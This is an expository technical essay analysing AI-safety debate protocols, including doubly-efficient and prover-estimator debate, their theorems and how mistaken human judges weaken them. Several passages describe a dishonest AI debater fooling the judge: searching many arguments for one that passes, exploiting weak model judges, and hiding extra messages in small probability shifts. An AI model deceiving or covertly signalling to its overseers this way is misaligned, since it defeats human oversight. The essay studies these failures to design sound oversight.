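Alice could try to cheat by overstating every probability slightly. No single overstatement would show up in a poll, but a thousand of them might change M's conclusion. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require M to be K-Lipschitz. This means that for any other oracle O′,

sup_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

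The left side is the largest change in M's probability of accepting, over all main questions x. The right side contains the largest difference between the two oracles on any small question z. So if no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, M's probability of accepting changes by less than K percentage points.

K is about 1 for a procedure that picks one dish at random and accepts the buffet if that dish is free of nuts. K can be as high as 400 for a procedure that accepts a menu only if all 400 ingredients pass, because 400 small changes add up. In general, K is at most proportional to T. K is small for questions like "are most of these dishes free of nuts?", where no single answer matters much, but not for the caterer's original question.

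The proof uses K to set the judge's tolerance. Let d be 150K, rounded up to a whole number. The judge accepts Alice's p̂ if it is within 1/(4d) of the share the judge observes. An honest Bob aborts if p̂ is at least 1/(2d) away from his own estimate, so with high probability he catches any large misstatement. Any smaller misstatements that get through have the same effect as replacing O with an oracle whose answers differ from O's by at most 1/d. By the Lipschitz condition, this changes M's conclusion with probability at most K/d, which is no more than 1/150.

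The same condition lets us compare a real judge with the ideal one. If people are two percentage points too lenient about every ingredient, the largest gap between H and O∗ is 0.02, and with K = 1, M's probability of accepting is off by less than two points. If people are instead right about everything except marzipan, which 90 per cent of them believe to be free of nuts, the largest gap is 0.9, and the condition allows M's probability of accepting to be off by almost 90 points. This limit is the same whether M asks about ten ingredients or ten million. The theorem therefore tolerates a small error on every question but gives almost no protection against a large error on a single one.

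A computer has checked the proof. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) announced a version in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step, and called the theorem fairly simple. According to the code's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version fixes the main question x as well as O before measuring K, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. For example, a menu with three ingredients doesn't need the K of a menu with 400. The check rules out gaps in the proof, but it doesn't show whether people's answers meet the theorem's assumptions.

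### Twenty million answers to one question

The judge's sample size in the paper is r = 192 d² log 100, where log is the natural logarithm. For K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, so r comes to about 20 million answers to a single disputed question. At one minute per answer, that is more than 330,000 hours of work. The number grows with K²:

| M accepts if | K | Tolerance | Answers to the disputed question |
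|---|---|---|---|
| one dish, picked at random, is free of nuts | 1 | 1/600 | 20 million |
| all of 10 ingredients are free of nuts | 10 | 1/6,000 | 2 billion |
| all of 400 ingredients are free of nuts | 400 | 1/240,000 | 3.2 trillion |

With these constants, the debate often takes more effort than having people carry out M directly. Carrying out M takes one answer per question, so for K = 1 the debate saves effort only when M asks more than about 20 million questions.

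The figure is not an estimate of how many answers a debate would need in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the paper's constants to keep the proof short, and the Lean version uses different ones, which they advise readers to trust if in doubt. For the same precision, the usual formula for opinion polls gives about 2 million answers. Most of these are needed because M may be right only two times in three, which leaves little room for further error. If M accepts true claims with probability 0.99 and false ones with probability 0.01, the same proof works with d = 10/3 instead of 150, and the honest side still wins with probability at least 3/5. The tolerance rises to 7.5 percentage points, and the number of answers falls to about 10,000 by the paper's formula and about 1,000 by the polling formula.

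Training may need even fewer. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, and worry only about systematic ones. A verdict that is right more often than wrong rewards honesty on average, so a developer doesn't need to be confident about each debate. Neither approach corrects a systematic error like the one about marzipan, and a long training run would teach the debaters to make the same error.

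The honest debaters must also meet the tolerance. For K = 1, the proof has Alice forecast the share of people who would say yes at every step, with an error of at most 1/1,200, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. This takes no human time, but it is a lot to expect of a forecaster. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model may assume AI systems are too powerful here, and ask whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough for the debaters.

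A tolerance also lets a dishonest Alice shift each probability a little and still win. Holland and colleagues show that she can use these shifts to tell the judge something unrelated to the question, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even if each shift is tiny. The verdict stays correct, but Theorem 6.2 assumes that O's answer depends only on the question put to it. A person who has absorbed an extra message over many rounds may answer the next question differently. Holland and colleagues suggest a further check for shifts that persist across rounds, which would give the judge more work.

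### An error rate for a fixed procedure

The Lipschitz condition doesn't give a better bound when the judge is wrong only rarely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't give a bound that improves in this case, but we can derive one in a few lines if M is fixed in advance.

Suppose M asks T questions, and let ε be the probability that H and O∗ differ on a question picked at random from a run of M with O∗'s answers. (If the answers are noisy, ε is the average gap between the judges' probabilities of saying yes.) Now suppose we run M once with each judge, using the same random choices wherever possible. The two runs are identical until the first question on which the answers differ. The probabilities of a difference at each of the T questions add up to Tε, so the runs differ with probability at most Tε, and M's probability of accepting changes by at most Tε.

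Suppose T = 1,000 and M would accept a true claim with probability 2/3 if it received ideal answers. To keep that probability above one half, the loss must be less than 1/6, so ε has to be below 1/6,000. Theorem 6.2 requires more: M must accept with probability above 2/3 when it runs on the real judge's answers, so a procedure that starts at exactly 2/3 has no room for error. One that starts at 0.9 can lose just under 7/30, which allows about one wrong answer in 4,300.

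These figures apply to one main question x. If a developer measures ε as an average over many menus, the errors may be concentrated in a few of them. The share of menus on which M moves by 1/6 or more is then at most 6Tε. To keep that share below 5 per cent with T = 1,000, the average error rate must be below one in 120,000.

The bound is based on the worst-case M. It is close to accurate for the menu, where a single false alarm about a harmless ingredient causes rejection. But suppose M makes queries about 1,000 dishes and accepts if more than half are free of nuts, and 700 are. The judge could be wrong about any 199 dishes, almost 20 per cent, without changing the conclusion.

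Tε is strict, but it has a great advantage over an error rate on cookbooks, because M determines which questions count and the debaters can't change M. Bob can still pick the worst of the T questions, but the factor T already accounts for that. So a developer could run M on a sample of menus, draw some of its questions at random, and have experts check people's answers to them before training any debaters. For a fixed procedure, then, an average-case assumption about the judge is enough, provided that the average error is small compared with 1/T.

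### When Alice writes the argument herself

Developers often have no finished plan to give the debaters. In the second caffeine example, the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and Alice must produce a plan, justify it step by step and carry it out. Complexity theorists call the plan and its justification a witness, w. M now consists of instructions to check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then to execute the plan.

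Theorem 7.1 covers this case for a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question, and Theorem 7.2 covers it for a noisy judge. Both reuse the earlier protocols, with w added to the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider problems of this kind arguably the most important for safety, since they include judging any plan that an AI system proposes and defends at length.

The definitions behind the theorems require that if the claim x is true, at least one w makes M accept with probability above 2/3, and that if x is false, M accepts with probability below 1/3 for every w of the permitted length. With O as the judge, this holds by assumption. If the judges are real people, no argument for a false claim may fool them, including arguments that nobody would think of without searching for them.

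The bound from the last section still holds for each argument, but each argument has its own ε. A developer who checks people's answers on typical arguments learns the typical ε, but Alice submits an unusual argument if it is more likely to win.

Suppose caffeine makes no difference to learning. Alice can still choose which exams count, how many weeks are enough and which students to include. Li and colleagues mention an unwritten rule that analysts shouldn't calculate results for hundreds of subgroups and then report the most surprising one. If Alice tries 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, she has a 64 per cent chance of finding an effect in at least one. She can then write a plan about first-year students with morning exams, and give a plausible reason for each restriction. Every step of the plan can look correct to the judge, because the fault lies in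 how Alice chose it and the judge doesn't see the 19 plans she discarded.

The same arithmetic applies to the judge's own mistakes. Suppose that only one argument in 1,000 for a false claim fools the judge, meaning that she rejects every objection Bob could make to it. If Alice submits the first argument she thinks of, she wins one time in 1,000. If she makes 1,000 independent attempts and submits the best, the probability that at least one fools the judge is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. With 5,000 attempts, it is above 99 per cent. To keep it below 5 per cent, the share of arguments that fool the judge would have to be below about one in 20,000 if Alice makes 1,000 attempts, and below about one in 20 million if she makes a million.

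No fixed share of errors is small enough for the theorem, because the dishonest debater in Theorems 7.1 and 7.2 has unlimited time. If w may be 300 bits long, she can search all 2^300 possible arguments for one that fools the judge, and a single such argument breaks soundness.

Alice can submit her best attempt only if she knows which ones will work. The theorems guarantee that she can find out, because a dishonest debater can use her access to O to test arguments privately before showing the judge any.

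Real attempts by one model aren't independent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of people. If the thousand arguments are variations on one idea, they may all fail together, and the chance that at least one fools the judge is then well below 63 per cent. But training reinforces arguments that have already won, so once one fools the judge, variations on it become more common.

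*Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports early experiments with this kind of selection, using self-play debates about programming problems, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. The debaters were Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the judges were weaker AI models. Instead of training the debaters, the experimenters let them produce several arguments and kept the best. Choosing among ten raised accuracy by 20 to 40 per cent, but in some cases it also let debaters exploit the judge. Deeper debates seemed more robust to this. The results are preliminary, and no person judged the debates.

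Letting Alice choose the argument makes completeness easier. If the judge wrongly believes that nutmeg is a nut, an honest Alice who has to defend a fixed menu containing nutmeg will lose. If the question is whether the kitchen can produce any menu without nuts, she can propose one without nutmeg. The judge could wrongly reject 999 out of 1,000 sound arguments, and Alice could still win with the remaining one. The theorems assume that the honest debater is given a valid witness, so they don't cover the effort of finding it. When the debater supplies the argument, false alarms therefore do little harm compared with missed flaws, and a single overall error rate for the judge doesn't distinguish between the two.

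A better M could make missed flaws rarer. In these protocols Bob can point to a step but can't explain what is wrong with it. Irving counts the use of counterarguments as one of the choices in designing M. If M let Bob state his objection before people answered, he could tell them how many subgroups Alice had probably tried. Fewer of Alice's possible arguments would still convince people after they heard the objection. But soundness would still depend on every argument she could make, and a dishonest Bob could search for misleading objections to true claims in the same way.

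### Errors on a limited subset, or a random one

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment "is fallible in many ways", and that developers usually replace it with a model trained on a limited number of human answers, which adds more errors. They regard Theorem 6.2 as a partial solution because it allows for noise. They leave open whether debate can verify some class of computations when O may be wrong on an arbitrary but limited subset of questions, and whether it can do so when the subset is selected at random but O's errors on it are arbitrary.

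For some procedures, the version with an arbitrary subset has no solution. In the marzipan example, M itself reaches the wrong conclusion from H's answers, and no debate rules can recover a fact that those answers don't contain. A positive result would need an M whose conclusion stays correct when a few answers are wrong, whichever ones they are.

When the subset is random, an argument with several separate flaws is much less likely to get past the judges than an argument with one. Suppose each question independently has a 1 per cent chance of being one that people always misjudge in the same way. An argument with one flawed step then gets past them with probability 1 in 100, and Alice has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that does among 100 such arguments. If every argument for the false claim has at least three flawed steps and Bob may challenge each of them, the probability falls to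 at most one in a million, and Alice needs at least a million arguments for the same chance. For computations with an exact mathematical definition, the PCP theorem provides a way to rewrite any proof so that a false one has flaws almost everywhere. But the theorem fails when the computation consults a black box, so a designer can't simply apply it to human judgment.

No later theorem appears to settle either version for debate as Brown-Cohen and colleagues posed it. Irving's proposal to let one debater overrule a small share of the judge's answers addresses the arbitrary subset, but it is a protocol sketch without a full proof. The closest theorem is for a setting without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) have a single AI system prove its claim to a verifier who can ask O a few questions. They cite a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this is impossible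 for computations in general, because the verifier has to check every answer if the conclusion depends on all of them being right. They therefore assume that M is ε-robust, meaning its conclusion stays the same if at most a share ε of O's answers change.

Robustness makes spot checks effective because the AI system has to misreport more than a fraction ε of the answers to change the conclusion. If ε is 1 per cent, each random check has more than a 1 per cent chance of exposing the misreporting, and 300 checks expose it with probability above 95 per cent. The full protocol also has to confirm that the system reported the right questions, and most of the work in the proofs concerns this step. In the most efficient version for robust procedures, the verifier needs a number of answers from O proportional to 1/ε.

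Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and that a conclusion means little if a few wrong answers could overturn it. Their theorem still measures truth by O's answers, but for a procedure whose questions don't depend on earlier answers, their definition of robustness also covers a mistaken judge. If M is 1 per cent robust with respect to the ideal answers and H is wrong on 0.4 per cent of M's questions, M(H) equals M(O∗). That leaves a margin of 0.6 per cent against misreporting, so the verifier needs about 500 spot checks instead of 300.

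Chen and colleagues suggest making procedures robust through redundancy, such as by rephrasing a question or asking several people. A meta-analysis of 100 studies might still be sound if readers wrongly included one study, but the menu of 400 ingredients would need a different design. If the AI system also writes the argument, the judge's errors have to stay below the 0.4 per cent limit in every argument the system could write, and testing typical arguments can't establish that.

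## Prover-estimator debate: correct answers on most questions

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out every step of M, which may be impossible for a large research question. Recursive debate, as in the prime count, takes far less work because the debaters expand only the part in dispute. But Bob has to know which of Alice's subclaims to challenge, and a dishonest Alice can split her claim so that he doesn't know which one to challenge.

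In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob no longer needs to know where the flaw is, but their guarantee then covers most questions rather than all. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint, so summaries of the preprint can be misleading.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

If x is the product of two large random primes, both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test to learn quickly that x is not prime. But nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors, and RSA encryption relies on this.

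Alice still claims x is prime. She cuts the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and says none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one interval, but if he could always tell which, he could factor x. So he guesses. Alice cuts the interval he chose into ten more, and he guesses again. After six rounds he has picked one interval out of a million, and at most two of the million contain a factor. The debate almost always ends on a true statement, so Alice wins.

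Bob could find a factor if he had unlimited computing power, as in the 2018 theorem. If he has only about as much as Alice, he faces the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest argument can defeat him even though both of them know it is wrong.

Human debaters encountered this problem without any cryptography. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes how they argued about physics questions in front of human judges. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. He starts from the answer he has to defend and looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. He argues that the subclaim holds and implies his answer, then repeats the process to defend the subclaim. After many repetitions, he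 either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Honest arguments can look much the same as dishonest ones. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out, less than half of the argument already took around 30 statements, and a mistake in any one of many of these could have undermined the conclusion. A dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake he can't locate, which is what an honest Bob says about the factors. A step that the judge picks at random is always right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one.

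Barnes and Christiano doubt that factoring itself would cause trouble in a real debate. An honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof behind a primality test is much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that none exists. They found no such difference in the physics arguments.

### Estimates instead of accusations

In the new protocol Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only says how likely each subclaim is, and Alice chooses which one to pursue. Suppose the question is whether caffeine improves learning, and both accept that the answer is yes if most of a given set of studies are sound and find an improvement. A debate of depth d has d splits, which count down from round d to round 1, and then a round 0 with the judge. It runs as follows:

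1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no with that probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns a small reward.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. She splits the claim into q subclaims, here one for each study.
4. Bob states how likely each combination of answers to the subclaims is. His probability for any single subclaim follows from this.
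5. The protocol draws one combination with Bob's probabilities and works out whether the claim would hold if those answers were right, which gives a 1 or a 0. If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's earlier probability for the claim. If she said "too high", she earns the opposite, and if she said "about right", nothing. Whatever she earns, Bob loses.
6. Alice picks a subclaim. The debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
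7. After the last split, the judge answers the one subclaim that is left, and this answer takes the place of the draw in step 5.

Until the judge comes in, the protocol compares Bob's estimates only with his own later estimates. If he gives the claim about caffeine a probability of 20 per cent, and his estimates for the studies then imply 70 per cent, Alice earns half a point on average for having said "too low". (The protocol also multiplies each reward by a weight, which grows from round to round.)

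The judge may need to see part of the evidence behind the last subclaim. A copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies that evidence, as in cross-examination.

### Bob only has to know as much as Alice

Return to the number x, and suppose for simplicity that the judge can check an interval after a single split. Exactly one of Alice's ten intervals contains a factor, and neither debater knows which. (With so few intervals Bob could check them all, but a real case would have far too many.)

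Bob says that x is certainly not prime, and that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, with equal probability for each. His estimates are consistent with one another, because one interval contains a factor in every draw, so Alice earns nothing from the split. He gives each subclaim a 90 per cent probability of being true. If Alice picks an interval and says "too low", she earns 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she earns nothing, and she would do no better by saying "too high".

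So Bob can defend himself without finding the factor. He only needs estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth, a property that computer scientists call outcome indistinguishability. Let μ be the distribution from which the main questions come, g(x) the true answers to the subclaims, h(x) Bob's probabilities for each combination z of answers, and f any test that Alice could carry out, with a result between −1 and 1. Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth up to δ if, for every such f,

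|E_{x∼μ, z∼g(x)}[f(x, z, h(x))] − E_{x∼μ, z∼h(x)}[f(x, z, h(x))]| < δ.

The left term is the test's average result on true answers, and the right term is its average result on answers drawn from Bob's estimates. The formula as written covers one split, and in later rounds the average is over all the subclaims that come up when these two debaters argue about questions from μ. Alice's reward is the result of one such test, and the proof shows she can't gain more than 2δ per round on average.

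Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a suitable Bob exists by building him from Alice. They start with an estimator who treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever one of Alice's tests can tell his estimates from the truth by δ or more, they shift the estimates in the direction the test indicates. This method is called online gradient descent, and a standard result about it implies that no such test is left after a number of shifts proportional to 2^q/δ². The resulting Bob consists of Alice's own tests plus some arithmetic, so he needs only a limited multiple of her computing power.

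Nobody could carry out this construction, because each shift requires the true answers. It proves that a good enough estimator of limited size exists, but training would have to find one another way.

### How errors in the parts affect the whole

Bob's defence also works when he is lying. Suppose x is prime and all ten of Alice's statements are true. Bob can still say that x is not prime and that exactly one of the ten statements is false. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but wrong by only 10 percentage points about each statement. With 1,000 intervals, he would be wrong by a tenth of a percentage point about each.

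Stability limits how far Bob can dilute an error like this. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever his probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, the probability he implies for the claim is within ρε of the truth. So errors can grow by a factor of at most ρ from the subclaims to the claim.

For a proof in which all q steps must hold, ρ = q, because Bob can be wrong by 1/q about each step and by 1 about the conclusion.

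The number is much lower when a majority of studies decides and two thirds are in favour. To overturn this majority, Bob has to make a sixth of all the studies come out false together. If he picks them at random from the two thirds in favour, each of those comes out false with probability (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. He is then wrong by 1/4 about each of these studies and by 1 about the conclusion, so ρ = 4, however many studies there are. For a set of exactly 99 studies, ρ depends on the size of the majority:

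| Studies in favour, out of 99 | Wrong answers needed to overturn the majority | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

An argument with 50 studies in its favour is as fragile as a proof with 50 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for fuzzy evidence, and compare it to a common check in meta-analysis, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

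The correction in the July 2026 version concerns this definition. The 2025 preprint used Bob's conditional probabilities, meaning his probability for each study given the answers already drawn for earlier ones. It called a split stable if the conclusion barely changed when every conditional probability stayed within ε of the truth. In the case with 66 studies in favour, if ε is 10 per cent, a Bob who keeps within this limit draws each favourable study as false less than 10 per cent of the time, whatever he has drawn before. Changing the conclusion takes 17 false ones in the same draw, which happens at most about once in 5,000 draws, so the argument looks almost perfectly safe by this standard.

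But the rules let Bob correlate his answers. He can leave every study as it is in 62 per cent of draws and make a random 17 false at once in the other 38 per cent. His overall probability for each study, called the marginal probability, is still within 10 percentage points of the truth, yet he overturns the majority 38 per cent of the time. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, so it accounts for this strategy. The preprint also required ρ to be below 1, so that errors would shrink as they passed from subclaims to the claims above them. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 for any split in which the subclaims affect the answer, and the protocol uses the rewards to compensate for the growth of errors.

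### Why the rewards grow

Each split lets a dishonest Bob shrink his error by a factor of ρ, so the reward for exposing him grows by the same factor. The initial reward has weight 1/ρ^(d+1), and round k has weight 1/ρ^k, with k counting down from d to 0. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the weights are 1/256 for the initial reward, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 for the three splits, and 1 for the judge's round.

Suppose the right answer is yes, Alice says so, and Bob states a probability of zero. This saves him the 1/256 that Alice would have earned from an honest estimate. If he then gives honest estimates for the studies, they contradict his zero by a full point, and he loses 1/64. If he stays consistent instead, stability forces him to be wrong by at least 1/4 about some study, and an honest Alice picks that one. If he gives honest estimates in the next round, he loses 1/4 × 1/16, again 1/64. If he stays consistent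 through all three splits, he is wrong by at least 1/64 about the last subclaim and loses that amount at full weight when the judge answers it. Whenever the lie ends, he loses at least four times what it saved him.

In general, let e_(d+1) be Bob's error about the main claim and e_k his largest error about the subclaims in round k. Compared with honesty, he gains at most

e_(d+1)/ρ^(d+1) + Σ_{k=1}^{d} (ρe_k − e_(k+1))/ρ^k − e_1 = e_(d+1) · (1/ρ^(d+1) − 1/ρ^d).

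Almost all the terms cancel, and for ρ above 1 the result is negative unless e_(d+1) is zero. So Bob's best reply to an honest Alice is to be honest about the main claim, which gives her a payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice gets an average payoff of at least 1/256 whatever Bob does.

The guarantee is tiny for fragile arguments. If 50 of 99 studies are in favour at each of three levels, the guarantee is 1 in 6.25 million. For a proof that splits into 100 necessary steps at each of three levels, it is 1 in 100 million, which is too small to train on.

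### Useful only for stable arguments, sound for all

A developer has to fix ρ in advance, and Alice may have no argument stable enough for that value. For example, a proof might have 100 steps and a single split, with the weights set for ρ = 4. An honest Bob would give Alice 1/16, or 0.0625. A dishonest Bob says that the proof fails because exactly one step is wrong, but that he doesn't know which. Alice picks a step, the judge confirms it, and she earns 0.01. Bob does better by lying, and Alice earns little even though her answer and proof are correct.

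In such cases the protocol is less useful because training doesn't reward Alice for some of the true things she knows, but it still doesn't reward her for false claims. The soundness argument relies only on Alice's inability to tell Bob's estimates from the truth, which holds however she splits her claim. Even if she produces an unstable argument full of subclaims that nobody can check, Bob can answer with estimates that she can't gain by disputing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that stability matters for usefulness but not for safety.

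The prover-estimator debate paper uses code review as an example. A reviewer often can't find the bug in a large change to a program, but can say where bugs are likely and give those parts a low probability of being correct. If the programmer's case depends on a single untested function, the reviewer's doubt about that function can defeat the case even if the code is correct. So the programmer has to supply enough tests that doubt about any one of them wouldn't change the conclusion. If the code fails in a way that neither side can locate, low probabilities are the correct answer, and the programmer can't show that any of them is unreasonable.

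One proposed way to produce stable arguments does affect safety. If a claim has many independent pieces of evidence, a vote among them can make a fragile argument stable, but the protocol doesn't check that they are independent. If 99 papers all used the same faulty dataset, a large majority could support a false conclusion, and the theorem would offer no protection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say developers would have to establish independence by other means.

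They also hope that most questions fall into two groups: claims that depend on every step, such as mathematical proofs, and claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. Debaters could then write the mathematical parts in Lean for a computer to check and leave the rest to prover-estimator debate. No one knows whether the important questions divide this neatly.

### What the theorems promise

Besides stability, the theorems require provability, meaning that Alice has an available strategy that correctly answers the main question and every subclaim in its decomposition. For example, a prover who correctly says that a number is composite but can't answer the subclaims in her own argument for it has no guaranteed payoff.

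Let A(x) be Alice's answer to the question x, L(x) the right answer, and V(x) Alice's total payoff. Theorem 6.1 has two parts.

Completeness: suppose provability and stability each hold with probability at least 1 − γ for a question drawn from μ. Then there is an honest prover such that, against an estimator of any size, for at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions,

E[V(x)] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1).

The average in this formula is over the protocol's random draws, with x held fixed.

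Soundness: for every prover there is an estimator of limited size such that

E_{x∼μ}[V(x)] < P_{x∼μ}[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here the average is over the questions too. The small error term η comes from Bob's imperfect estimates, and a larger Bob can make it smaller. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a prover who is right on 80 per cent of questions earns at most 0.8/256 + η on average against such a Bob, while an honest prover earns at least 1/256 on every question for which provability and stability hold.

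Bob's size is at most proportional to q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question. With q = 9 subclaims per split, d = 3, and η = 1/25,600, the bound is about 7 × 10^18 · n, ignoring the constant factor. With q = 99, 2^(3q) alone is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem treats q as a small constant, and a trained estimator might need far less than the bound allows. Still, the proof gives little reason to expect that an estimator of practical size could handle the majority vote among 99 studies.

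Theorem 6.2 turns the payoffs into a statement about training. It uses the Stackelberg equilibrium, which describes games where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply to it. Alice has to lead, because the proof constructs Bob from her particular strategy. In practice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to Bob for every update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply. The theorem states that in any equilibrium of this kind, up to a small tolerance α,

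P_{x∼μ}[A(x) = L(x)] > 1 − 5ε.

The developer chooses ε, the allowance for failures. If ε is 1 per cent, a trained Alice gives the wrong answer to fewer than 5 per cent of questions. This bound is 5ε because 2ε covers questions for which provability or stability fails, ε covers the slack η, and 2ε covers training that stops a little short of equilibrium.

The share of questions on which provability or stability fails must be much smaller than ε. On such a question, an honest prover may be wrong about the final subclaim and lose almost a full point, while on other questions she can count on only 1/256 of a point. The proof allows each condition to fail on a share of questions of the order of ε/ρ^(d+1), which is about one question in 25,600 when ε is 1 per cent, ρ = 4 and d = 3.

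Averages enter at five places:

| Part of the theorems | Where the average enters | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | x is a random draw from μ | Questions from another source |
| Provability | Holds with high probability over x | A few questions that the honest prover can't argue correctly |
| Stability | Holds with high probability over x | A few questions with only fragile arguments |
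| Soundness | Bounds Alice's expected payoff over x | False answers that pay on some questions |
| Final answers | Alice is wrong on less than a share 5ε of x | Which questions she gets wrong |

The last row matters if some questions are more important than others. If μ consists of 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 per cent, up to 499 of the answers may be wrong, and they could all concern the same drug. None of these averages is taken over the judge's answers.

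### A payoff that is right only on average

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their result as average-case. They prove that the payoffs lead the debaters towards correct answers, but not that the judge can tell which debater is right on every question. A single payoff is random and correlates only imperfectly with correctness.

The correlation can be weak. In the debate about ten intervals, a proof that needs all ten has ρ = 10, so the initial reward with one split is 1/100. An honest prover who defends a real prime against an honest Bob earns 0.01 every time. A prover who lies about a composite number earns 0.1 in nine debates out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth. Anyone who looked at a single debate would probably conclude that lying earns more. Over many debates, the losses cancel the gains, so the liar averages zero and the honest prover comes out ahead. A developer can therefore use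 the average reward to see whether training has worked, but can't use the reward from one debate to decide whether to believe its answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed that an average-case analysis was necessary, but left proving it as an open question. In October 2026, Li and colleagues showed that it is unnecessary for the same class of stable problems. In their protocol, Alice splits her claim and answers every subclaim, as before, but Bob gives no probabilities. He checks whether the split is stable enough, and if it isn't, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the structure of her argument.

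In the case where Alice counts two thirds of the studies as favourable, he picks one of those at random, each with equal probability. If the majority is really against her, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the studies, so he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a misreported one. After three splits, a false answer to the main question leads to a false answer at the bottom with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1/64. If Alice is honest and her arguments are stable, she never loses.

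About 190 such debates, with the judge giving one answer in each, would expose any false claim with 95 per cent probability. Each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does, so neither has to commit to a strategy first. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Alice still can't win with a fragile argument, even if her claim is true.

They also show that as long as people's judgement is treated as a black box, no change to the rules can remove this limit. Suppose the questions at the bottom of an argument are all different, and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. To be right 95 per cent of the time, the judge and an honest Bob together need at least 0.9 × ρ^d answers from the oracle, even if they can see the whole argument. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, the minimum is 58 answers. For a proof with 100 necessary steps at each of three levels, the minimum is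 900,000 answers, compared with a million for an exhaustive check.

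## What a mistaken judge does to prover-estimator debate

The 5ε in Theorem 6.2 is an average over main questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count Alice's answer as wrong only if it conflicts with what O's answers imply, so if Alice shares the judge's mistake about marzipan, her answer counts as right.

We can instead measure errors against the facts by letting the actual judge H answer the last subclaim and keeping the ideal judge O∗ as the standard.

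### Putting H into the last round

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give no bound for a mistaken judge. The derivation below is original, but it follows their proof of Theorem 6.2 and changes only the last round.

Let p be Bob's probability for the last subclaim, and let a be Alice's bet that p is too low (1), too high (−1) or about right (0). Let H and O∗ be the two judges' answers (1 for yes, 0 for no), and let e be the share of debates in which H and O∗ differ.

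1. Alice's last reward is now a(H − p) instead of a(O∗ − p). The difference is a(H − O∗), which is 0 if the judges agree and at most 1 in size if they don't. The earlier rewards depend only on the debaters' statements and the random draws, so they stay the same. Alice's average payoff therefore changes by at most e.
2. Suppose the trained Alice is wrong on a share w of main questions. By Theorem 6.1, some estimator would hold her average payoff to (1 − w)/ρ^(d+1) + η with an ideal judge, and so to (1 − w)/ρ^(d+1) + η + e with H. The trained Bob comes within α of his best reply, so Alice earns at most α more than this.
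3. An honest prover would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) on average with an ideal judge, whatever Bob does. With H she earns at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) − e.
4. At equilibrium the trained Alice earns at least as much as the honest prover would, up to α. Together, these steps give

(1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) − e − α ≤ (1 − w)/ρ^(d+1) + η + e + α.

Multiplying by ρ^(d+1) and rearranging gives w ≤ 2ε + (η + 2α + 2e)ρ^(d+1). The theorem sets η = ε/ρ^(d+1) and requires α to be smaller than that, so

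w < 5ε + 2eρ^(d+1).

The judge's errors can therefore raise the bound on the share of wrong answers by as much as 2eρ^(d+1). The factor of 2 is there because mistakes can both raise a dishonest prover's payoff and lower an honest one's.

| ρ | d | Error rate e that adds 5 percentage points | Error rate e at which the bound is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 640 | 1 in 32 |
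| 4 | 2 | 1 in 2,560 | 1 in 128 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 in 10,240 | 1 in 512 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 200 million |

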